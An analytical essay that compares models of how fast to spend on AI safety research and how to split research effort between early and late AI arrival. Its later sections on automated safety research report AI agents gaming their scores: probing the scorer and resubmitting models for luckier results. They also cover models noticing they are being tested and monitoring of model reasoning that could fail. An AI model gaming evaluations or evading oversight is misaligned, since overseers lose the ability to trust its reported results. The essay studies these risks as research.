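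The decade Ord set aside for field-building ended in 2024, so on his schedule direct research should now be taking a larger share. When the discussion reopened on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, one reader thought the field still lacked the talent and power it needed, and regretted that it had not put more into growth. Another thought that people who expect AI very soon had too much influence on the debate.

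### Aiming at early or late arrival

Another reader of Ord's essay countered that, if most safety research will happen after year 20, a researcher who starts now will do a much larger share of all the work if AI arrives in 10 years than if it arrives in 50. Cotton-Barratt (2015) quantified this idea in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* by comparing an extra unit of work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with a unit aimed at AI that arrives in the 50 years after that ("later").

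He assumed that nobody knows how hard either problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years is then about as likely to produce the solution as going from 1,000 to 10,000. In other words, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, and one more unit adds a chance proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work the problem will have received by the time somebody needs the answer. This gives his direct model:

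value of soon work / value of later work = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon).

Here p is the probability of facing each problem, and n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates:

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
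| Total work by the deadline, later to soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Using the median values, work aimed at AI arriving soon is worth about 3.3 times as much as work aimed at AI arriving later (0.22 × 1.5 × 10), even though AI was more than four times as likely to arrive later.

The direct model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do. Cotton-Barratt's growth model instead assumes that each problem attracts attention in proportion to the work already done on it, so a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase decades later. Under this assumption, soon work is worth 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66 times as much as later work, which reverses the direct model's preference for soon work.

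The models give different answers because an extra year of work adds to the final total in the direct model and to the work done so far in the growth model. Suppose researchers have so far spent 10 years on the soon problem and 30 on the later one, and the final totals will be 1,000 and 10,000. In the direct model, one extra year raises the final totals by 0.1% and 0.01%, a ten-to-one advantage for soon work. In the growth model, the same year raises the work done so far by 10% and 3.3%, and these percentage increases last until the deadline. Under logarithmic returns only the percentage matters, so the large amount of future work on the later problem no longer reduces the value of adding to it now. The advantage of soon work shrinks to three to one, which is too little to make up for the soon problem's lower probability.

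Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. The growth model's assumption that attention grows exponentially until the deadline is generous to later work. But the estimates vary so widely that one person's numbers could firmly favor soon work and another's later work. The direct model gives 0.12 with all the lowest estimates and 153 with all the highest. He concluded that the two kinds of work were of similar value and that the field was perhaps neglecting early arrival. He suspected a social reason for this neglect, since somebody who spends 20 years preparing for a 1% chance of AI coming soon will very probably look foolish afterward.

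The ratio of probabilities has since risen from 0.22 to more than 1, because a 20-year window that opens now runs to 2046, well past the median of 2038 in Ord's recent forecast. That strengthens the direct model's case for soon work. The growth model is harder to update, because much of the safety research of the past few years concerns models like today's, so the ratio of past work may have fallen from 3 to below 1.

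### How fast to spend a fund

Neither model deals with saving, but Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* does. In his model, donors start with a fixed fund and decide once a decade how much of it to spend on safety research. If they have paid for enough research when artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) arrives, humanity survives and the donors can use whatever money is left. Otherwise everybody dies. The donors don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is required.

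Spending early protects against an early arrival, while investing pays for more research in total and leaves more money at the end. In what Dickens called a toy model, the best schedule depends on the median arrival date. With a median of 2050, spending peaks at about 3% of the fund a year. With a median 100 years away, donors spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even with a median ten years away, they spend only 5% a year. The rates are low partly because leftover money has value in the model. In an earlier version without that feature, donors spent much larger shares.

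Dickens also tried a version of the model for labor in reply to a reader. People can't save labor as they save money, but they can spend their time training others. If that training returns 20% a year and the median date for AGI is 2050, the best plan is to do nothing except build capacity until 2050. This is an extreme form of Ord's growth argument, and the plan would be a disaster if AGI came in 2035.

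### Research, influence and the S-shaped curve

The most detailed of these models is by Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. A single funder controls all the money for AI safety and can spend it on research or on influence over the companies and governments that shape AI. Both build up as stocks. With Cook's own estimates filled in, they change each year by

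research: R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R

influence: I′ = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

where x and y are the year's spending and c falls over time as more people compete for influence. The small exponents mean steeply diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research budget adds only 23% to that year's progress, so spreading a sum over two years produces 62% more research than spending it all in one. The last terms represent decay. Research loses about 3% of its value a year, while influence loses half in less than three years.

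Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, P. If AGI arrives, the chance that things go well is

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(P − P₀))),

which is an S-shaped curve. At the bottom of the curve, extra work hardly matters because the problem is still far from solved, and at the top it hardly matters because success is nearly certain. One more unit of preparedness does about 6.5 times as much good when the chance of success is 50% as when it is 4%. The funder chooses the spending schedule with the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates and discounted at 2% a year to allow for other catastrophes and surprises.

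Cook and Corlouer solved this for three levels of difficulty, in which AGI arriving in 2022 would have gone well with a probability of 25%, 10% or 4%. These are the approximate shares of the fund that the optimal schedule spends each year from 2022 to 2030:

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
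| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Actual spending was at most 3% a year. Compared with spending 4% a year forever, the optimal schedule raised the discounted chance of success by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. The essay's figures for the hard cases vary slightly from place to place.

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near and slower spending if it is far away, because of the S-shaped curve. A funder near the bottom of the curve who has decades can let the money grow until it is enough to reach the steep part, but one who has only a few years has to try to get there now. The size of the fund matters for the same reason. The funder saves with a tenth of the assumed money and spends at a much higher rate with ten times as much.

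Cook and Corlouer's spending rates are much higher than Dickens's, but they expected the fund to grow by 20% a year at first, slowing gradually to 8.5%. At 20% growth, a fund that spends 12% a year still gets bigger.

### Why an expected alarm raised early spending

These results assume that AGI arrives without notice. Cook and Corlouer also added an alarm, after which the funder knows exactly how much time is left. When the alarm came six months before AGI and the funder could spend 10% of the money in that time, their measure of success rose by 36%. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it rose by 56%.

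In the model, a funder who was counting on an alarm spent more beforehand. Cook and Corlouer called this "perhaps unexpected", as one might expect such a funder to save for the alarm. Their inputs may explain it. They guessed that earlier work would matter a lot and that money would be of little use in the final months, when few people would have the access and skill to do useful research. Doubling the research that already exists speeds up last-minute research by 23%, compared with only 3.5% for doubling the money available after the alarm. An alarm therefore makes finished research and established relationships more valuable but adds little to the value of cash. It also raises preparedness toward the steep part of the curve, where each unit of earlier work counts for more.

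Different guesses would reverse the effect. In a follow-up, Cook assumed that money would be as productive after the alarm as before it, and he thought that leaving out the alarm would then probably have led to faster spending. So whether a funder should save for an alarm depends on what money could still buy after it sounded, which is probably different for research than for, say, extra security guards at a data center.

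The 36% and 56% figures are unreliable. Early readers noticed that the value of late spending in the model depends on the unit of money, because the exponents before and after the alarm differ. The choice of unit should not affect the result. If research spending is $100 million a year before the alarm and $800 million a year after it, and the effect of earlier research is ignored, late spending produces 35% as much per year as early spending when measured in millions of dollars (800^0.05 against 100^0.3), but about 1% as much when measured in dollars. The main results do not have this problem because they include no alarm.

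People would probably also fail to recognize the alarm. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* compares the situation to people in a room with smoke coming under the door, who hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. If AGI has no equivalent, funders could have plenty of evidence and still spend the last six months arguing about it.

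### Other criticisms

The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". Cook and Corlouer thought its biggest weakness was that it leaves out research that other people pay for. It also assumes that the arrival date is fixed, so influence cannot slow AI down, and that returns to spending are constant, even though a young field may be short of good projects for a while.

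Treating all donors as one funder is convenient but questionable. A donor who controls a tenth of the money has to consider that the others may cut back when she spends more. The problem then becomes a game between donors, and the best spending schedule for one donor can differ from the best schedule for all.

In the comments on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, one reader thought a discount rate of 2% a year was much too high for catastrophes other than AI. A lower rate would slow the spending. In a second model from the essay, a field builds up its capacity and then uses it in a burst of direct work, which peaks after the most likely date for AGI. A commenter wondered whether such an odd result refuted the model. The result is less odd than it looks because the assumed distribution of dates has a long tail. The most likely date therefore comes well before the median,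 and more than half of the probability falls after it.

It is better to vary all the uncertain inputs at once. Cook did this in the follow-up, a month after the original essay, and looked for spending schedules that worked well across many possible worlds. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before then and 6% afterward. He used few samples and called the results preliminary. They are still a better guide than the range of 5% to 35%, because each figure in that range was calculated as if the funder knew how hard the problem is and had the right odds for the date.

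Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much funders would gain from more accurate timelines by comparing a distribution with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. A funder who correctly switched from being sure of the later distribution to being sure of the earlier one could raise the chance of success by 35% by changing the spending schedule. A correct switch in the other direction could raise it by 20%. Shifting confidence by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference, so funders have little reason to keep refining a forecast that already gives both distributions substantial weight.

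### What has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer's assumptions about money failed almost at once. They estimated the wealth available to effective altruism, the movement behind most AI safety funding, at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy 18 days after they published on 24 October 2022. They had assumed that 15% of the total, rounded down to $4 billion, would go to AI safety. The same share of what remained was about $2.3 billion, and the 20% growth they had assumed was no longer plausible. When the fund is smaller and grows more slowly, the model's optimal spending rate falls.

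The shorter time expected to remain has the opposite effect. When they wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2040 for AGI, which was 18 years away. Ord's median of 2038, for a somewhat different kind of AI, is less than 12 years away. That falls between the first two columns of the table, so if everything else were unchanged, the medium-difficulty rate would be between 12% and 30% a year.

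Other conditions have also changed, above all who does the research. Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and in one week that year about 6% of its research computing went to safety. If that week was typical and half the spending was for research, Anthropic used more than $160 million worth of computing on safety in three months. Cook and Corlouer's model leaves out research like this, which philanthropists do not pay for. The 2022 rates are therefore best read as history. A donor today has to ask what research the companies will not do, and setting a fixed percentage of her fund to spend does little to answer that.

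*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) discusses a model by Charles Jones in which society should spend a substantial fraction of its income on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Chevalier points out that Jones does not say who would spend the money.

### Dividing a company's computing power

Inside an AI company, safety research competes with other work for chips. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled this competition in several papers dated November 2026. The papers use a scenario from the AI Futures Project that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this takes 18 months, and there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control during that time. The company puts 50% of its computing power into making models more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into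 serving customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months.

At any moment,

monthly hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. With 5% of computing power on safety, S grows by 0.086 a month, so each month of research removes about 8.3% of all the danger still to come. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, and quadrupling the safety share makes learning only 1.5 times as fast.

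Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines who should give up computing power for safety. In the model, if customers can lose up to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, taking computing power from them at a constant rate raises safety's share to 14.8% and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety research early lowers it to 51% with the same loss to customers. Safety then starts with more than a third of all computing power and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Starting early helps because knowledge gained early gives protection from then on, and because customers lose less at the start, when the models are weaker and the company has fewer chips.

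Taking the computing power from capability research would remove 25% more danger per unit than taking it from customers, because slower progress also gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. But customers would wait longer for better models, and for the chips that become free once capability research is finished. If customers could use almost all of those chips, the computing power for extra safety research should come from customers. If they could use none of them, some should come from capability research as well.

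The result also depends on how much of its computing power the company already uses for capability research. Above about 64%, capability research is the better source in either case, because cutting it loses so little time. Anthropic's accounts show that it spent at least 73% of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 on something other than paying customers. Gan concludes from those figures that the company should slow its capability work. However, the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64%.

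### How far the results depend on safety productivity

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, fitted the figure of 0.086 a month to a guess by the AI Futures Project, not to observations of safety research. The project had guessed that outside assessors with the power to cap risk would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this as equivalent to pausing capability research for the first 12 months while safety research continues. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386 (−ln 0.25), and 40% to 0.511. The pause itself adds 0.018, so a year of safety research has to reduce 1.386 to 0.493, which means multiplying it by e^(−12 × 0.086).

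The productivity is therefore one group's guess about a policy, converted into other units. If the guess had been 60% instead of 40%, the same equation would give about 0.037 a month, a little over two fifths of the fitted value.

That difference could decide whether a government can keep its promises. Gan considers a regulator who promises that the monthly hazard will never exceed 4.9% and that no stage of AI development will come more than a year late. Without safety knowledge (S), the final model's hazard would be 57 times that limit, so S has to reach at least ln 57, or about 4.05. At the fitted productivity, S grows by at most 0.236 a month even with every chip working on safety, so reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as the fitted value, as it is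 under the "60%" guess, no plan can keep both promises.

At 69% of the fitted value, a plan exists in which the company first uses all its computing power for safety for a year. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat its original development path with 12.5% of the total instead of 50% and use the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, but customers get nothing for 30 months.

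| Productivity of safety research, relative to the fitted value | What follows in the model |
|---|---|
| 100% | Holding the hazard at the ceiling delays development by 12 months |
| 69% | The lowest level at which the year of safety research keeps both promises |
| 57% | Below this, no plan keeps both promises |
| 50% | Holding the hazard at the ceiling takes 25 months of delay |
| 25% | It takes 52 months |
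| 16% | Below this, computing power taken from capability research removes less danger than the same amount taken from customers |
| 0% | Cutting capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points |

The surprising result in the last row follows from the hazard formula. If safety research achieves nothing, a slower company only spends more months running dangerous models.

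The choice between taking computing power from customers and taking it from capability research is much less sensitive to the model's assumptions than the estimated chance of catastrophe is. Doubling the productivity hardly changes the comparison, and only a very large reduction reverses it. The catastrophe percentages are only as reliable as the guesses behind them. They also assume that the danger ends after the 18 months. If it continues, the plan that takes computing power from customers at a constant rate leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99%.

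Gan's work on timing also considers Ord's nearsightedness. A year's pause is best at the very start if safety research is equally productive throughout and its results stay useful, and this holds even if productivity triples as models improve. Waiting is better only if half of the early knowledge also loses its value. The best time to pause is then about month nine, but this lowers the chance of catastrophe by just three percentage points more than pausing at the start. For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom (2026) instead favors moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He judges outcomes by the interests of people alive now, many of whom would die without the medical advances that AI might bring, so delay does more harm in his model.

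These plans also assume that the company follows them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies that take 18 months to reach the final stage. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. That difference depends on the same fitted productivity. If a year's pause would leave the risk above about 49%, rather than at 40%, the model could no longer explain why competing companies would put half their computing power into capability research.

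Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would let a regulator in this position reduce the loss to customers. If the regulator can rule out only productivities below 69% of the fitted value, it has to impose the plan that leaves customers with nothing for 30 months, and they lose 13% of five years' services. The loss falls to 4.1%, with the same promises kept, if it can rule out everything below the fitted value. The evidence would have to show how much a piece of research lowers the danger from later models, which counts of papers or solved test problems do not measure.

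## Composing an AI safety research portfolio

In the models of when to spend, safety research is a single thing that money or computing power can buy. But anyone running a research program has to choose among projects that differ in how soon they produce useful results, how long those results last and which assumptions about future AI they depend on. Sorting projects into stockpiles, standing readiness and surge capacity makes these differences easier to see.

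### The three forms in research

A research stockpile consists of tested training methods, evaluations (which measure what a model can do or tends to do) and written procedures, such as a plan for investigating a model that may be hiding something. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) also suggests keeping some alignment methods (ways of making AI systems behave as people intend) in reserve. If models began to resist shutdown, for instance, a company could switch to a training method that makes resistance less likely, provided somebody had already developed one.

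These stores become outdated as models change, some much faster than others. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues took a training method that had worked well on models of up to 4 billion parameters and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise, though they suspect they could have adapted the method better. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that their methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the original ones. Their benchmarks became outdated sooner, because the old questions are too easy for stronger models and somebody has to choose new ones.

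Tools and concepts seem to last longer than particular results. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that tests a model's behavior in simulated conversations. Chen and colleagues were still using it on newer models the following August. Wen and colleagues scored their experiments with a measure from 2023.

Other methods could suddenly stop working. Monitoring that depends on reading a model's written reasoning would fail if developers switched to models whose reasoning people cannot read. In an interview published as *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80000_Hours, 2026), Ord says that research leading to such models could be among the most harmful ever done if it also made them much more capable.

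Standing readiness in research means having a team that already works on safety, has access to the newest models and can use a large amount of computing power without applying for it first. Daily research keeps the team's skills current, so it needs fewer drills than a reserve factory, but its access to models is less secure than its skills. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, points out that the safety community has close ties to today's leading AI companies and would lose much of the influence these give it if other companies, a government project or China took the lead.

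A team's skills can also fade while its output grows. Ord remarks that a researcher who hands a four-hour task to an AI system misses the understanding she would have gained by doing it. A team that relies on AI this way could therefore become less able to judge its own work.

Surge capacity in research consists of uncommitted money, trained people who currently do something else, and AI systems that can do research. Money is easy to hold in reserve but hard to spend quickly. MacAskill and Taylor doubt that funders could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, because new projects and new researchers take time to get going. People who left the field will need to catch up on current models. AI systems are unusual because this reserve improves every time a company releases a better model, even if safety funders spend nothing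 on it.

### Where the comparison with supplies fails

A mask stockpile must hold one mask per nurse per shift, but every AI company can use the same training method at once. The newsvendor problem of how many units to stock before demand is known therefore becomes a problem of how many different methods to develop.

Stored research is also harder to test than a stored drug. A laboratory can check whether the drug still works, but nobody can fully test a method for aligning AI that is more capable than people until such AI exists. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers can reliably test their solutions only on models weaker than humans. How long a method will remain useful is therefore partly a guess, and the method may fail the first time anybody needs it.

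Some research results also lose value when the wrong reader sees them. An evaluation is less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an AI system doing research names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being examined. Unlike an expired mask, however, an outdated result can still be the starting point for a better one.

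### Splitting effort between early and late arrival

An organization has 100 units of effort. Some projects will be useful only if dangerous AI arrives early, which has a probability of 0.3, and others only if it arrives late, which has a probability of 0.7. Returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's models. If x units go to the early case, the organization wants to maximize

0.3 ln(x) + 0.7 ln(100 − x).

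At the best split, one more unit adds the same expected benefit in either case, so 0.3/x = 0.7/(100 − x) and x = 30. The best split is therefore 30/70, the same as the probabilities.

Now suppose that other people will add 200 units to the late case before AI arrives, as governments and companies become more worried. The condition becomes 0.3/x = 0.7/(300 − x), which gives x = 90. The best division of all 300 units is still 30/70, which puts 210 units in the late case, but other people supply 200 of those. The organization should therefore put 90 of its own 100 units into the early case and 10 into the late case, even though late arrival is more than twice as likely.

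This result is sensitive to several assumptions. Each row in the lower part of the table makes one further change to the case in which others add 200 units.

| Assumption | Early/late split |
|---|---|
| Nobody else does anything | 30/70 |
| Nobody else does anything, but half of the early work stays useful if AI arrives late | 60/40 |
| **Others later add 200 units to the late case** | **90/10** |
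| Others have also put 100 units into the early case | 20/80 |
| Each of the organization's late units grows to three before AI arrives | 50/50 |
| Success is worth 50% more if AI arrives late | 67/33 |
| Returns follow the square root of the work, so they diminish more slowly | 47/53 |

The second row shows how much staleness matters. If nobody else contributes and a share t of the early work keeps its value, x = 30/(1 − t), up to the limit of 100. An organization whose early work keeps 70% of its value should aim everything at early arrival, because that work also provides most of what it needs for the late case.

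The fifth row covers recruiting and training. If each unit invested in the late case grows to g units, x = 30 + 60/g. With g at 10, the split is 36/64, close to what it would be without the 200 units from other people.

Being wrong about other people does much more harm in one direction than in the other. The next table shows the loss from each split as the share of all work, in both cases, that the organization would have to lose to be equally badly off.

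| Split chosen | Cost if others add nothing | Cost if others add 200 units |
|---|---|---|
| 30/70 | None | 14% |
| 50/50 | 8% | 5% |
| 90/10 | 64% | None |

A 90/10 split leaves almost nothing for the late case if the expected help never comes. If there is an even chance that it won't come, the best split is about 41/59, much closer to 30/70 than to 90/10. The 64% figure is somewhat overstated, because an organization that saw no help coming could close some of the gap with later budgets. But it could not make up for slow work, such as training people or founding a new field, that it should have started years before.

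### The case for broad timelines

People who disagree about whether to prepare for early or late arrival mostly disagree about which row of the first table applies. In his Forethought essay of March 2026, Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to hedge against early arrival, when the world will be least prepared. He thinks people who already work on AI safety are hedging strongly against it and may even be betting on it. If he is right, their situation is closer to the row in which others have already put 100 units into the early case, and the next researcher should probably work on the late one. Ord admits that it is hard to know what the whole field is doing, and nobody seems to have counted how much work goes into each case.

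Ord's best example is writing another book after *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, and on his forecast a new one would come too late only about one time in five, so it would keep 80% of its expected value. He had previously believed there was no time for another. He makes a similar case for founding organizations, building up research fields and rising through a government department. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, Ord guesses that it will still be the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

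He also concedes that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable now, sometimes by enough to outweigh the risk of finishing too late. This is the same effect as the 200 units.

If AI arrives late, the world will have changed by then. By 2035, different companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have made voters much more eager to regulate AI. Ord therefore wants people preparing for a late arrival to avoid plans that depend on today's companies and politicians, and to consider some plans that look impossible now.

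In the July interview, Ord put more emphasis on dividing the work. A town near a volcano needs an evacuation plan in case it erupts within a year, and earthworks to divert the lava in case it takes ten. Different people can work on each. Ord thinks people who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should take it. He adds that people avoid long projects partly because they would feel foolish if AI arrived first, but that feeling foolish would not show that they had chosen wrongly.

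### When early arrival offers more leverage

MacAskill and Taylor ask how much good a given effort would do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. For work to prevent AI takeover, they multiply the reduction in risk by the value of the future it would protect. That future might still go badly, for example if a handful of people seized control of the world's resources.

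Taylor estimates that a future without takeover is worth 29% more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, and MacAskill estimates that it is worth 54% more. They think a very early arrival makes extreme concentration of power more likely, while a very late one gives authoritarian states more influence. On these estimates, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI arrives in 2035 does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if AI arrives in 2027.

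They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition, because an early arrival would leave the field short of people. Funders have more leverage if the arrival is closer to 2035, because there will have been time to build organizations that can use the money. They tentatively favor focusing on dates around 2045 for people trying to improve how the future goes if there is no takeover.

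The advice for funders and researchers is more convincing than the numbers behind it. MacAskill and Taylor say that a different date could easily have come out best if they had made their estimates on another day. Their figures for the value of the 2027 future also differ by a factor of almost five (0.21 and 0.044, where 1 is close to the best possible). But the point about who can start immediately does not depend on those figures.

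People who want most of the field to concentrate on early arrival also argue that an early arrival is riskier, so there is more risk to remove. They say it is easier to plan for too, because the companies, models and officials will be much like today's. They expect work aimed at early arrival to help more with a late arrival than work aimed at late arrival would help with an early one, which corresponds to the 60/40 row. Many of them also think an early arrival is more likely. With the 200 units from other people, each extra percentage point of probability for early arrival moves three more units to the early case, which gets everything once the probability reaches 33%.

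The claim that early work stays useful deserves the most scrutiny, since it alone can decide the matter. Research skills and auditing tools plausibly stay useful, but a detailed plan that relies on one company's current management is much less likely to. Some people also think the field should put more effort into slowing AI down, since research is less likely to succeed in time if AI arrives soon.

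In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney finds the arguments for earlier dates slightly stronger and suggests acting on roughly the 30th percentile of one's timelines. On Ord's forecast, that would be about 2033. Delaney would still have people at AI companies and in key government jobs focus on very early dates and high-school students on later ones, even if they all agreed about the probabilities. This seems right, so advice on timelines should depend on who receives it.

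### AI systems as surge labor

One popular plan is to leave much of the safety work to AI systems once they are capable enough. As MacAskill and Taylor note, a funder could then run as many equally skilled copies as she could afford. Wen and colleagues paid about $22 an hour for each of their AI agents. At that price, $10 million would buy about 450,000 hours, or more than 220 years of full-time work. The limit would be computing power, which AI companies would also want for other purposes.

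The agents in that study worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

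Chen and colleagues gave agents a broader task in August. For each of ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear, five agents looked for training methods that would reduce it without making the model less capable. Their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the ten kinds, and on those seven the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

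In one experiment that came closer to the real plan, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Another version of the paper has a more careful title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which better describes the work because people had chosen the score that the agents were trying to improve.

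Agents did much worse without one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 each to spend on running the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws while the agents worked, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

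Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that AI had written the work, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. But a second model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. At the end of October, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) still found that people played a pivotal role in creating benchmarks with agents, especially in coming up with ideas. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven leading models on 36 long research tasks and found that the models differed more in reliability than in their best results. In an emergency, reliability may matter more than an occasional brilliant run, since there would be little time to sort the good runs from the bad.

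A research director planning for an emergency can already count on AI labor for problems where results can be scored reliably. She should expect future agents to do more than current agents can, but leaving every open-ended question for them would be reckless.

### What AI labor needs beforehand

AI agents that do safety research need a clear target. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is now designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting flaws in them. Good evaluations take time to make and check, and nobody can make one for a kind of misbehavior that nobody has noticed. Building evaluations in advance therefore lets AI agents start useful work sooner, much as early vaccine research let factories start producing vaccines sooner in 2020.

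Earlier human research helps too. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from one of their runs, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. Each figure comes from a single run, so this is only weak evidence that a larger stock of published work would make a later surge more productive.

Work that must be done in sequence limits AI labor too. Training runs in the August study took about 30 minutes, so one chip could complete up to 48 a day. But some dangerous behavior may appear only after a model has worked on a task for several days. If each experiment takes five days and depends on the last, only six can be done in a month, however many agents are available. Chen and colleagues worry that this will make alignment research improve more slowly than AI capabilities. Long experiments are therefore good candidates to start now.

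The plan is also serial. In the version that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of AI helps to align the next, and people have to establish that each generation is safe before relying on it. If each assessment took six weeks, assessing five generations would take 30 weeks.

How much AI labor could add also depends on how long AI is capable enough to help but not yet too dangerous to use. MacAskill and Taylor expect this period to be longer if AI arrives late, because progress will probably be slower. If AI labor provides the 200 late units in the allocation example but also adds 50 units in the early case, the best split changes from 90/10 to 55/45.

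### Checking the results

Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute think automated research could lead people to believe that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AIs doing it are not trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research consists of judgments that people often get wrong without realizing it, such as how much a test on a small model reveals about a large one. Training rewards AI systems for work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers miss. There will also be far more work to review. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but here a developer might discover the mistake only after releasing the model.

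Current systems already give some grounds for concern. In the weak-to-strong study, agents used tricks that none of the researchers had foreseen, such as working out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching how their score changed. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that current agents were not good enough at locating cheating, which limits the natural remedy of using AI to find it.

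Even honest agents will produce false successes if they try enough ideas. If 150 useless methods each have a 1% chance of passing a test by luck, there is a 78% chance that at least one will pass. Requiring a second, independent test with the same error rate reduces that chance to about 1.5%. Both agent studies tested their methods on data that the agents had not worked on, which takes the fewest resources of any protection available. The second test works only if it does not have the same flaw as the first.

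Bowkis and colleagues do not claim that the plan must fail, but they want researchers to find out now how well agents handle hard judgments, for example by giving them completed projects whose outcomes the models could not have seen in training. Bowkis and colleagues also propose planting errors in a collection of papers to see which errors reviewers miss. An organization that intends to rely on AI agents for research should run such tests well before an emergency, for the same reason that a government should test a reserve factory.

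### Projects that fail together

A large portfolio of safety methods can be no safer than a single method if they all fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai give the two extreme cases. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail under the same conditions, all ten fail together 10% of the time.

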